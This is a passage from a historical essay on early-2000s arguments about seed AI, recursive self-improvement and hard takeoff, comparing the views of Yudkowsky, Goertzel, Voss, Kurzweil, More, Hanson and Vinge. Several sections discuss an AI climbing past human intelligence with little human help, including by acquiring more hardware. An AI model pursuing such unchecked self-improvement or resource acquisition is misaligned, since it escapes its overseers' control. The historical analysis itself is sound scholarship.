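He added that Kasparov has no chess cortex either. Kasparov uses his ordinary visual cortex and the powerful concepts he has formed through years of play. This example somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's case, because it shows that a general mind can master a subject without a special sense for it, as programmers do. A codic modality might still save a weaker mind much of that effort. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with one might write programs better than people can while its general intelligence was still relatively primitive. If so, it could begin useful work on itself long before it reached human level. But he had no working codic modality to test the idea with.

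### From an industry to a small team

In early 2000, Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI was too big for any one project with realistic funding. *The Plan to Singularity* proposes spreading the work over the whole software industry. Volunteers would write an open-source framework called Aicore, which companies would at first use to find bugs and edit programs. He also planned Flare, a programming language in which programs and data share a format that is easy to label and alter. People would pay for these tools because they made software cheaper, and each improvement would bring the tools closer to understanding code.

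Yudkowsky had worked out the sequence backwards from the seed AI. Its turning point was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea from Dan Clemmensen, another Singularitarian. An AI that could translate machine code into Flare and back could read every part of its own program, and so optimize it. Meanwhile, copies of the AI around the world would exchange the heuristics they discovered, although he worried that all the interesting results might come in the first two days.

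Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to be enough. A self-optimizing AI might be very efficient and know many coding tricks, yet be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. It would still need "a fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness". The last step was therefore to build the seed AI itself, using the commercial versions as raw material. Nobody had started on any of it, and Flare, the easiest part, consisted of half a megabyte of notes.

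By the summer he had a shorter plan. In May he released a new version of his design notes, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." His notice for the Foresight Institute, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, presents it as a guide to building a general intelligence and treats self-modification as a set of issues that arise in doing so. Yudkowsky later wrote that this better understanding of general intelligence might allow a project to succeed with fewer resources. The Singularity Institute dropped the open-source industry in favour of a private research team and three stages of a seed AI.

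### The milestones of August 2001

Yudkowsky set out the three stages in "Milestones for GISAI", named after *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), the next version of his design. He now described Flare as only a better tool, which would not determine the AI's structure.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, later divided the mind into layers that help explain the milestones. The bottom layer is code, and the next is senses such as vision or the codic modality. Concepts are built on the senses; the concept "three", for example, depends on being able to perceive or imagine three things. Thoughts combine concepts as sentences combine words, and deliberation is a series of thoughts.

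The programmers must first get each part to work in isolation, then get all the parts to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. They choose this thought in advance, select the symbols for it, and debug the system until the thought runs and changes what the AI is imagining. They must not write special code for this thought, so the machinery that produces it has to be general.

After that, Yudkowsky expected work on symbols, thoughts and deliberation to happen at the same time. In his example of a symbol, the programmers first write "three billiard balls" by hand. It could consist of a remembered picture of three balls and a procedure that pairs each ball in a new scene with one in the picture. If no ball is left over in either, the scene has three. The AI should be able to use the symbol to recognise three balls and call up an example of them, and to apply the symbol to something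 it is imagining.

The programmers then add "three sets of four billiard balls", other ways of perceiving how many things there are, such as counting, and a hand-written symbol for "number". Next they delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and see whether the AI can form it again. At first they arrange every step in advance. Later they put the AI in a model world where the symbol is obvious and useful, and leave it to form first that symbol and then the more abstract "three" by itself. The last and hardest task is for the AI to form "number" without help.

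Thoughts begin as templates with blanks, which the AI fills with different symbols. With enough templates, it can string together simple plans or descriptions, at about the level of "See Spot run". Eventually it can combine symbols without templates, as freely as people combine words into sentences. Deliberation starts with a scripted image triggering a single scripted thought. The next stage is a real sequence of thoughts, even if the thoughts still come from templates.

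Yudkowsky expected the AI to deliberate first, then build thoughts freely, and only later have much success with symbols. He guessed that an AI with real sequences of thoughts, a few templates and hand-written number symbols might already learn tic-tac-toe, but called this optimistic. The AI might need many more templates and have to form "three billiard balls" for itself. The table gives his other expectations for an AI that already has real sequences of thoughts.

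| How the AI builds thoughts | Its symbols for number | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| From many templates | Several hand-written ones, such as "three" and "four" | Thoughts take over jobs from small pieces of code |
| From many templates | A hand-written "number" as well | Thoughts become a little intelligent and adaptive |
| Freely | A hand-written "number" as well | Serious intelligence and occasional creativity |
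| Freely | A "number" that the AI formed itself | The project moves on to its next phase |

He said that he had left out much, including memory, the senses and the difference between imagining a fact and imagining a goal. He also did not explain in the post how an AI in a model world would form a symbol that nobody had choreographed, which is where it has to start learning for itself. His use of billiard balls shows that he had moved some way from his 1999 position. The AI still has to understand its own code, but its first concepts could now come from a small artificial world of the kind O'Regan had suggested.

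The Eurisko-like tuning of heuristics continues in the background throughout. As the AI's thoughts get better, they replace pieces of its Flare code. Once it has general intelligence, it can work on "the drop into machine code", when it stops relying on Flare and writes its own machine code. Yudkowsky wanted the structure of its Friendliness to be complete by then, and thought that the remaining work "begins to look more like teaching and less like programming".

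### Three stages, and what people do in each

Yudkowsky grouped all this into three stages:

1. The AI reaches for general intelligence, and its self-modification is unintelligent. People design the mind, write its code and its first symbols, and choreograph its first thoughts.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand and modify its own design, and drops into machine code. Programmers still fill out the general intelligence and help the AI to make the drop.
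3. The AI brings its skills up to human level, above all its skill at design, or acquires more hardware, until it reaches the Singularity. People teach it whatever they know or whatever it asks about, and deliberately train it in design, cognition and what Yudkowsky, for want of a better word, called philosophy.

The first two stages overlap, because the AI starts to work on itself deliberately before its ability to deliberate is complete. Yudkowsky expected the third stage to pass faster than the others, even if it took more human effort in total, because explaining an idea is quicker than programming it.

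Yudkowsky gave three answers, each for a different purpose, about when a hard takeoff, a climb past human intelligence without much further human help, would begin. For planning, he made the conservative assumption that the AI would get a real humanlike intelligence only in the third stage, after "a heck of a lot of work", so that developers would not count on self-improvement to do their work for them. For safety, he assumed that a takeoff could conceivably begin in the second stage or even the first, when the AI is still modifying itself unintelligently. His best guess was that it would begin after the AI had a humanlike intelligence but well before that intelligence equalled a person's.

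Yudkowsky's best guess in 2001 depends on a distinction between the kind of intelligence and the amount. In 2002 he used the word "infrahuman" for an AI whose intelligence is basically like a person's in kind but substantially inferior. He suggested testing for this by whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind at the other end. Such an AI could understand and redesign programs, though slowly and not very well, and advantages in speed and perception would make up for some of its weakness. His 2001 guess thus agrees with his 1998 expectation that the snap would begin short of human level.

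Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know which of them were necessary. This doubt about his own design is why his safety assumption differed from his best guess. If an AI could take off without some human ability, developers could not assume they were safe just because they had not built that ability yet. The same doubt leaves the best guess with little support, since nobody had built an AI that reached even the end of the first stage.

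### The advantages of a digital mind

Yudkowsky wrote the 2002 paper for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. In it he placed general intelligence before self-improvement. He argued that people evolved from animals that had very complex brains but no general intelligence, whereas a designed AI would more likely start as a "complete but imbecilic mind" and become more complex. Its designers could then use whatever intelligence the whole mind had to improve the parts.

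At first the AI would work only on small pieces of itself for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success, such as how quickly it retrieves a memory. But if it became a real general intelligence, Yudkowsky thought it would probably have several advantages over people.

Several of an AI's advantages come from hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2002 could carry out billions of steps a second, so an AI might do simple, routine thinking far faster than a person even if its difficult thinking was slow. Computers are also good at exact calculation, recording what they have done and copying things without loss. An AI can also get more hardware. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the part of the brain behind the forehead grew sixfold, relative to other primates, in the five million years that led to modern humans. If computing power doubles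 every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He acknowledged that intelligence depends more on software than hardware, which weakens the comparison.

More hardware could also go to a single mind. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. People have to cooperate on hard problems because they cannot build one big human being. AIs might exchange thoughts, memories and skills directly, and a project might never split its computers among several AIs.

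Other advantages depend on an AI's access to its own workings. People can observe their thoughts, but not the neurons that produce them or the way their memories form. An AI could inspect and change its own low-level processes, add a new sense like the codic modality, and move computing power from one part of its mind to another. It could also combine deliberate thought with fast automatic procedures, as if Kasparov could write a search program and feel its results as intuitions about the board.

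The rest come from the limits of evolution, which keeps a change only if it is immediately useful. Living cells have 64 three-letter words in their genetic code but use them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution cannot give a spare word a new meaning, because this would damage existing genes throughout the organism unless they all changed at once. Programmers routinely make such coordinated changes. They can also leave out tastes and drives that helped human ancestors survive but now work against people's goals, such as a preference for chocolate over lettuce.

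Yudkowsky also listed advantages on the human side. People have about a hundred trillion synapses, more computing power by his estimate than any supercomputer of the time, built-in support for recognising patterns, and a design that has worked for a long time. He also warned that a real AI might not have the strengths of ordinary software, because he thought it was no more a computer program than a person is a cell. For example, a mind on fast hardware could still think slowly if each thought took trillions of steps.

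The last advantage on his list was recursive self-improvement. When an AI improves one of its parts, it becomes partly the cause of that part, and a later gain in its intelligence may let it improve the part again. Yudkowsky called this self-encapsulation. As long as the AI has taken over only a few small parts, these secondary gains are small too. He described how its share of the work might grow:

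- At first the AI and a programmer together do no better than a programmer with an ordinary optimizing compiler.
- The AI then improves a handful of components, but the work mainly serves to measure its progress.
- Later it does a significant part of the work, though nearly all the creativity still comes from people.
- Eventually it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are either better at it or have more time.

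People are ahead in all four phases, so even the last of them comes before a hard takeoff.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky thought the accelerating growth of human knowledge was a poor guide to what a seed AI would do, although many people who expected a rapid rise pointed to it. He divided any self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement the improver stays the same, while in strong self-improvement better content makes the improver itself more intelligent.

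Human culture is a weak case of self-improvement. Writing and mathematics make further discoveries easier, so knowledge grows roughly exponentially, but the brains making those discoveries have stayed much the same. The evolution of human intelligence is also a weak case. Each useful gene opened the way to others, but natural selection itself did not become more effective. A seed AI would be a strong case because its discoveries could change the part of it that makes discoveries.

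Yudkowsky concluded that the two histories do not limit how slowly or quickly a seed AI could grow. Its early growth could be slower than exponential because its improver starts out very weak, whereas culture had capable human brains from the beginning. Its later growth could be faster than exponential because the improver may itself be growing.

The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement doesn't determine whether growth will speed up or slow down. Suppose that a body of knowledge starts at 100 units and that an unchanging improver adds 10 per cent a year. After three years there are about 133 units. If the improver gets better in proportion to the knowledge, its growth rate rises from 10 to 11 and then to about 12 per cent, and the total reaches 137. The difference is small at first but widens every year. But if each discovery makes the next one so much harder that the growth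 rate halves every year, the total is 118 after three years and never reaches 122.

Yudkowsky gave one reason to expect a slow start. An early AI might look for improvements as a chess program looks for moves, by searching a tree of possibilities in which every further step multiplies the number of branches. It would then need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, and the kinds of improvement it could find would remain limited. For this reason he warned in 2002 against hoping to bootstrap from an unintelligent core, and wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He offered no equation for what would happen next. Eight years later Anders Sandberg, in a survey that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes, found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

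The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is also not entirely sharp, because it depends on what counts as the improver. In February 2002, Goertzel illustrated degrees of self-modification with three kinds of brain, and Yudkowsky classed the ordinary human brain as a weak self-improver and the two imaginary ones as strong. But a scientist who learns statistics becomes better at making discoveries, and so does a Novamente that rewrites the schemas it uses for learning. The improver has not changed if it is only the neurons or the C++ code, but if it includes the learned methods, it has improved, and human culture no longer looks like a purely weak case.

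## Other views of the time: Voss, Kurzweil, More and Hanson

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about when an AI should begin to rewrite itself, but both expected the rewriting to take it past human intelligence. Some of their contemporaries thought self-rewriting would matter less. Peter Voss thought an AI would improve mainly through ordinary learning. Ray Kurzweil expected steady progress across the computer industry to produce superhuman intelligence. Max More and Robin Hanson doubted that a self-improving AI could quickly outpace the rest of the world.

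### Voss: a machine that learns like an animal

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the same planned book as Yudkowsky's paper of that year, describes a prototype that Voss was developing at Adaptive A.I. Inc. He defined general intelligence as the set of basic skills that let a system acquire knowledge and abilities in any field. By this definition, a database of a million facts about animals has no general intelligence, while a dog has a good deal.

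Voss thought that a general learner needs senses, a memory and some way of acting on a real or simulated world. It must also be able to:

- remember and recognise patterns in what it senses;
- relate these patterns by similarity, difference and association;
- learn and carry out actions;
- use feedback from a system of goals;
- adjust its own settings, such as how fast it learns and how much noise it tolerates.

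Voss claimed that abstract thought, language and logic are elaborations of more basic abilities and require no others. He aimed first at roughly the intelligence of an animal, and called work on language or logic at this stage "a costly sideshow". Goertzel's baby AI, by contrast, learned partly through conversation, and Yudkowsky's was to start with code. Voss and Shane Legg, who co-wrote part of the chapter, also criticised Novamente because its programmers had written its high-level reasoning by hand. They suspected that its concepts would have too little connection with anything it had sensed, and that it would fail in unforeseen conditions.

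The prototype ran on an ordinary personal computer. Voss proposed testing it in simulated two-dimensional worlds, for example as a guard watching the monitors of a factory. It would learn what the factory normally looks like just by scanning it, and a trainer would show it some minor disturbances. It should then report green for normal, yellow for a minor disturbance and red for anything else, and look more closely whenever something seemed wrong. In other tests it would learn the names of a hundred objects, or find its way past obstacles to hidden rewards. Voss acknowledged that earlier programs had done all of this many times. He wanted capabilities that were "learned, not coded", with one system doing all these tasks without being programmed for any of them.

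Voss called his design a seed AI, but he used the term more broadly than Yudkowsky. He meant a system that starts with a few well-chosen abilities, written by programmers, and uses them to learn about the world, greatly increasing its knowledge and skill. It begins to improve its own design deliberately only once it understands that design. Most of its progress therefore comes without changing its source code. Teachers can speed up the learning, but the system must also be able to learn by exploring.

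Voss argued that language and logic could be left until later because people differ only slightly from other higher animals in their genes, and evolution crossed the gap quickly. This suggests that what other animals lack is small, but not that a machine can learn it. A dog arguably has every ability on the list, yet it can't learn to program however much experience it has. Voss also rejected evolving a general intelligence, partly because nobody had a measure of general intelligence for evolution to optimize. The lack of a measure would be as much a problem for his own final step as for Goertzel's.

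### Kurzweil: hardware, the brain and a gradual merger

Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, began with hardware. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a written conversation published in February 2002, he estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 a second. From the price of computing over the twentieth century, he projected that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023, and that one cent would buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains.

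Kurzweil expected the software for AI to come from studying the brain. He wrote that researchers had already produced satisfactory models of at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to understand the whole brain well enough to recreate its abilities by 2029. He was confident partly because the genome, he said, compresses to about 23 million bytes of useful information, only half of which describes the brain's starting state. He thought copying the brain was one workable route to AI, though not the only one.

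More objected that programming tools were improving only slowly. Kurzweil replied that software productivity also grew exponentially, doubling about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors. He cited speech recognition software, which in 1985 cost $5,000, knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2002, a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training.

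Kurzweil's forecast rested on a simple feedback loop. People who know more about building computers build more powerful ones, and more powerful computers help them learn faster. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If people also spend more on computers each year, the doubling time shrinks.

The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil in a 1999 e-mail that his assumption about how knowledge increases computing power was too pessimistic, because inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip layout that doubles the computing done by the same number of components together give a fourfold gain. The two men agreed that the truth lay somewhere between their assumptions, but they also found that an assumption well short of Moravec's changes the result drastically. If computing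 power grows with the square of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in the calculation that Yudkowsky had taken half seriously. Whether the rise was gradual or sudden therefore depended on the exponent, which neither man had measured. Kurzweil remarked on how easily the infinite result arose and simply assumed that the real process would stop short of it.

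Kurzweil expected a gradual rise. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, an online discussion in June 2002, he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Machines would then "soar past" human intelligence because their hardware would keep improving and they could copy knowledge to one another, which brains cannot do. Yet he put the Singularity itself in the mid-2040s. By then people would have begun to merge with the machines, for instance by placing billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of their brains. He considered the new intelligence human because it would come from human civilization.

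Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how superintelligent AI could arrive so long before the Singularity. Kurzweil replied that the first machine to pass the test would not change history at once. People would have to build many more, the machines would have to develop into true superintelligences, and nanotechnology and other fields would have to mature. Vinge thought a second and third generation might follow within weeks. Yudkowsky also asked what the two guests would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted there would be such a clear threshold, since AIs could already improve themselves within narrow limits, which would gradually widen.

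A few days later, Goertzel defended Kurzweil on SL4 as someone who helped people understand the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) answered with *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He complained that Kurzweil expected industry to produce superhuman AI and then carry on at the same pace. He recalled asking Kurzweil at a meeting why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky also thought that Kurzweil's belief in inevitable curves left individuals nothing to do, because admitting that somebody could hasten or improve the Singularity would mean admitting that it might fail or go wrong.

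The first complaint is partly unfair, because Kurzweil's equations do let better computers speed up discovery. But he fitted them to a century in which people did the inventing, and the equations stay the same when machines take over that work. He gave no reason to expect the old curve to continue after that change. Yudkowsky was also wrong to suggest that Kurzweil allowed only for copying the brain, as the conversation with More shows.

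### More and Hanson: what might slow it down

More and Hanson had objected to the idea of a sudden rise four years earlier. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before the debate moved to the Extropians list.

More noticed that most people doubted whether anyone could build a human-level AI, but accepted that superintelligence would soon follow if someone did. He thought human-level AI could be built, but doubted that superintelligence would soon follow. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to produce anything more intelligent. Speed alone would not give an AI better ideas about intelligence, and people can also get more thinking done by dividing it among many researchers. The AI would still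 have to wait for experiments and work with slower minds. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries".

Max More expected the effects to be gradual even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, since they first had to change how they worked. In the 2002 conversation he added that companies often got little from good customer-relations software when they had not reorganised or given employees reasons to use it. Kurzweil thought such delays mattered less, because organisations unable to change would not be the ones to thrive. He compared rigid cultural and religious attitudes to stones in a stream, and pointed out that farmers who still plough with oxen have not slowed Intel down.

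More's business examples show why an invention takes time to change the economy. They apply less to an AI working on its own software, which may need little from outside except computing time. His argument about ideas is more serious, because an AI that doesn't know how to make a better mind gains little from being able to edit its own mind. But cognitive scientists have never been able to edit their own minds, so their failure to find out how to make a better one is weak evidence about an AI that can.

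More did not rule out a runaway AI, but he thought superintelligence was more likely to come from networks of computers and their users, or from closer links between people and computers. He expected people to become posthuman in stages, some earlier than others. He put this "Surge" between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

The economist Hanson focused on how hard each improvement would be. He imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If the first round takes 100 days and the job stays equally hard, each round takes about 1 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many rounds fit into 28 years. But suppose the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so that each is 2 per cent harder than the one before. After 70 rounds the engineer is twice as smart, but a round now takes about 200 days.

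Hanson gave several examples of the second pattern. Students learn how to learn, yet the benefits of further schooling eventually shrink. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design. Damien Sullivan noted in a post to the Extropians list that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why replacing the engineers should turn exponential growth into an explosion.

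Yudkowsky could answer that nearly all these cases are weak self-improvement, because human brains stay much the same in them. But these were also the only long records of self-improvement anyone had, and none of them supported an explosion.

Hanson also challenged Yudkowsky's calculation of ever faster doublings once AIs take over chip research. He wrote that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible. He said it left out what he considered the most important part, better rather than faster thinking.

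His own estimate was that, with a brain's worth of computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. That interval depended on how quickly the AI could build new technology, and for this he relied on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. He described his own knowledge of the subject as that of a good amateur.

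Hanson accepted that growth might one day become extremely fast. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) distinguished two modes of economic growth. In the slow mode, people's preference for spending now over saving limits growth. In the fast mode, only the amount of wealth in the world limits investment. Past trends suggested a change to the fast mode in about 150 years, and a new technology could bring the change sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment. A smarter or faster computer would not necessarily do this. It would make some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but need not make it grow faster from then on.

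He also accepted that within a century some people would probably copy their minds into computers, run them faster and begin to modify them. Hanson later wrote that an upheaval as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions might lie ahead, and in 2008 he resumed his argument with Yudkowsky about a single self-improving AI.

### Vinge's replies

Vinge expected a fast rise by analogy with evolution. Natural selection must test every change in the real world, while people can imagine the result of an action before taking it and so adapt far more quickly. He expected computers to run such simulations faster still. In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that human progress had accelerated for about a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the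 same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster in the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until they were powerful enough. Hanson answered that if computing power then came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years, which was still slower than Vinge seemed to expect.

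Vinge still expected a "superfast" transition, though he wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. In his reply to More, he also described how the idea might fail, using an invented rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this rule, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware raises a program's effectiveness to 3 on some scale, a millionfold improvement raises it only to 6. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 using something like this rule to explain why every attempt at a very large software system had collapsed, but he did not claim it was true.

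He suggested watching how programmers built their largest systems. If they still specified everything exactly, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years "animals" might be the best word for the most powerful systems.

On 16 September he ranked the possible outcomes for the list. He considered a very hard takeoff, spread across a great many small connected devices, the most likely. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because nobody would learn to manage the complexity of software. Which of these two came true would depend largely on software. Computers amplifying human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into one larger organism.

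Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped to examine a definite theory, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that superhuman intelligence would bring big changes. He thought Vinge's opinions about when and how fast these changes would come were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

### "A historical footnote"

More and Hanson questioned how far self-improvement could go, and Matt Gingell questioned whether it would matter. In May 2000 he replied on the Extropians list to Yudkowsky's announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. He had only skimmed the document, but he thought it required too much of the first program, which he said should be "a burbling infant".

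Gingell thought, for example, that programmers should connect a powerful learning system to the raw pixels of an image and let it develop its own data structure for objects, rather than write one for it. They should not tell it which sensors belong to which limb either, since it could discover this by moving. It would learn in the same way about cause and effect, planning, and the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. Anyone who built such a machine would have solved the problem of general intelligence, he wrote, and "self improvement at the source code level will be a historical footnote".

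Dan Fabulich replied that a machine with no built-in knowledge would need millions of years and a great many trials, unless it could tell at once how good its learning system was. Gingell answered that learning is not blind search, since a child stops touching a hot stove after one or two burns, without first trying thousands of random strategies. Fabulich said that children learn this quickly because evolution has already stored much information about the world in their genes. Gingell sympathised, but asked whether they could at least agree not to hand-code anything that a baby cannot do. Fabulich refused, citing the advantages that Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to have over people, such as the ability to develop new senses. Gingell pointed out that many attempts at flight had failed before one worked, and that a learning machine might just need a faster computer, as the aeroplane had needed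 a lighter engine.

Fabulich's argument about genes is about how much knowledge programmers should build into a machine. Even if he was right, people might supply that knowledge without the machine rewriting itself. But Gingell's conclusion is too strong, because a machine that can learn anything can learn to program, and could then work on its own successor. Self-improvement at the source-code level might therefore contribute little to the first general AI but still determine what happens afterwards. Voss's plan allows for both, since learning comes first and redesign later.

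The table compares these positions with those of Goertzel and Yudkowsky. An empty cell means that the author gave no answer.

| Author | First step | When self-modification enters | Length of takeoff | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | An AI that people can talk to and teach | After it learns software engineering; from 2002, in its schemas first | A few years | Build and teach it, then join the global brain |
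| Yudkowsky | A mind that programmers assemble part by part | From the beginning, though blindly at first | One hour to one year from transhuman AI to the Singularity (1998 estimate) | Build the mind, then teach it |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence, by any of several routes | When superhuman minds create better ones | Perhaps a month or two, or a day or two | Build it or, on some routes, become it |
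| Voss | A general learner at about animal level | Settings from the start; design once it understands itself | | Write the basic abilities and help to train it |
| Kurzweil | Brain-scale hardware and models of the brain | Already, within narrow limits that widen | About 16 years, from 2029 to 2045 | Merge with the machines |
| More | Closer links between people and computers | | Years, decades or centuries | Become posthuman in stages |
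| Hanson | New kinds of mind, including copied human ones | When copied minds begin to alter themselves | No sudden takeoff; fast economic growth in about 150 years | Take part as copied minds |
| Gingell | An infant-like learner with raw sensory data | After general intelligence, as a footnote | | Build the learning system |

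## Does self-modification build the first general AI, or come after it?

Gingell thought a machine able to learn anything would have little need to rewrite its source code. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both wanted an AI that rewrites itself, but they disagreed about when rewriting could start to help. They argued about this on SL4 in 2002. The February debate was about what self-modification is, and the June debate was about whether programming or English would be easier for an AI to learn.

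Yudkowsky and Goertzel agreed more than their pathways suggest. On 19 February Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI. Self-improvement would take 10 per cent, as would Friendliness, his term for a goal system that stays benevolent as the AI rewrites itself. Nine days later Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, described Novamente as a seed AI that could start a hard takeoff once it was complete. So both thought a seed AI must have general intelligence. They disagreed about whether an AI with only a little general intelligence could improve its own code and so help people build the rest.

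The order could also affect how quickly AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. Goertzel suggested in June that this gap would be smaller if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, and Yudkowsky agreed. An AI that had worked on its own code from the start would presumably be good at it by the time it reached human level, while one that had started with English might still have to learn how.

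### Programming or English

Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand source code far better than human language at every point in its development. The AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, whereas human language is in another galaxy. Goertzel quoted his reasons in a reply of 23 June:

- An AI can experiment with code much more easily, so it gains experience faster.
- Code does not refer to an outside world that the AI cannot see into.
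- The AI can find its own solution to a programming problem, while in language it needs the one that people use.
- It can think in its own concepts, without having to handle human ones that depend on human senses.

The speed of experiment is an advantage. An AI could write ten thousand versions of a sorting routine overnight and time each of them, because a computer can check whether a list is in order. To hold ten thousand conversations, however, it would need people to talk to.

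Many programs are harder to check because they refer to the outside world. A payroll program is correct only if it follows the tax law, and the AI cannot discover the law by running the program. The AI's own code contains both kinds of problem. The AI can measure inside the computer how quickly it retrieves a memory, but to find out whether it gives good advice, it has to see what happens to the people who take it. Yudkowsky's plan started with the parts the AI could measure inside the computer, so his argument shows how an AI might begin to improve itself, but not that the same method would take it as far as general intelligence.

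Being free to use its own concepts would help an AI most when it writes something new. But it would start by changing a program written by people, who chose the names and divided the program into parts for their own reasons.

Goertzel thought that rewriting code in an intelligent, goal-directed way was harder than mastering human language. He expected an AI to understand human knowledge long before it could drastically improve its own program. He argued that language requires broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking, whereas programming requires complicated inferences, which is why most people can't do it.

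Goertzel's example was a sentence about every man having a dog that every girl likes to call by a special pet name. To understand it, a reader has to recognize that the dog depends on the man and that the pet name may depend on both the dog and the girl. People rarely say such things, but programmers write the equivalent all the time, for instance when they put one loop inside another. Goertzel also set a modest standard for language. His AI had to communicate acceptably and ask questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it did not have to pass for a human.

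However, how hard people find something is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Compilers in 2002 easily handled loops inside loops. But a program given the sentence "Anna left the ice cream in the car all afternoon" could not have inferred that the ice cream melted unless somebody had supplied it with facts about ice cream and warm cars. Goertzel admitted that an AI might have an easier time than people with complex logic. If so, the broad knowledge that language requires could be the greater obstacle.

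Goertzel's better argument was based on how people learn to program. They read other people's code, work with experienced programmers and practise. Without the first two, he wrote, learning would be far slower, because each programmer would have to invent every method of analysing a problem. Mathematicians likewise read proofs and learn from them which strategies tend to work, although textbooks seldom state those strategies. He expected an AI to learn such patterns of thought from people too.

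Yudkowsky was not sure that people learn patterns of thought from one another. He predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how an AI would extract these patterns from human statements. Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed understanding of how schema learning could do it. He asked how Yudkowsky would approach a difficult theorem, if not with strategies from proofs he had read.

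This is good evidence about people, who cannot test ten thousand ideas overnight. A machine that can do so may need fewer examples. Still, most of a beginner's experiments are bad, and examples from experts help show which experiments are worth trying.

### Three kinds of self-modification

Goertzel began the February argument with a division into "possibilities A, B and C", which he soon agreed was crude. On 27 February he tried again with his three kinds of brain: the human one, whose basic learning mechanisms stay fixed, one that can also adjust its components, and one that can rebuild itself entirely. Yudkowsky counted only the first as weak self-improvement. He thought the second deliberately changes the contents of its mind, while the third deliberately changes its source code. This distinction does not fit Goertzel's examples well, because his example of an adjusted component was a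 new neurotransmitter, which changes how a brain works rather than what it contains.

Goertzel's own plans also make the boundaries look uncertain. In his first self-modification experiments, Novamente was to rewrite its schemas but not its C++ code. This resembles a human brain learning a new method of thinking. If it counts as self-modification, a taught AI starts to modify itself as soon as it learns a better way to learn, perhaps in its first lessons.

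Christian Szegedy, another member of SL4, doubted that the three kinds differ in principle. Szegedy pointed out that almost all reasonably complex systems are universal Turing machines, meaning that each can compute anything the others can, given enough time and memory. A system that can only rewrite its schemas could therefore simulate one that rewrites its source code, and the two would differ only in efficiency.

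Szegedy wrote that to establish such a difference mathematically, Goertzel would have to describe the relevant tasks exactly, choose a measure of efficiency and show that the systems differ by it. This usually requires proving a lower bound, which means showing that no program on a given system can do the task in less than a certain time. Szegedy said that such proofs are almost impossible for most systems and tasks. He added that if Goertzel had important results of this kind, complexity theorists would be discussing them so much that he would have heard about it.

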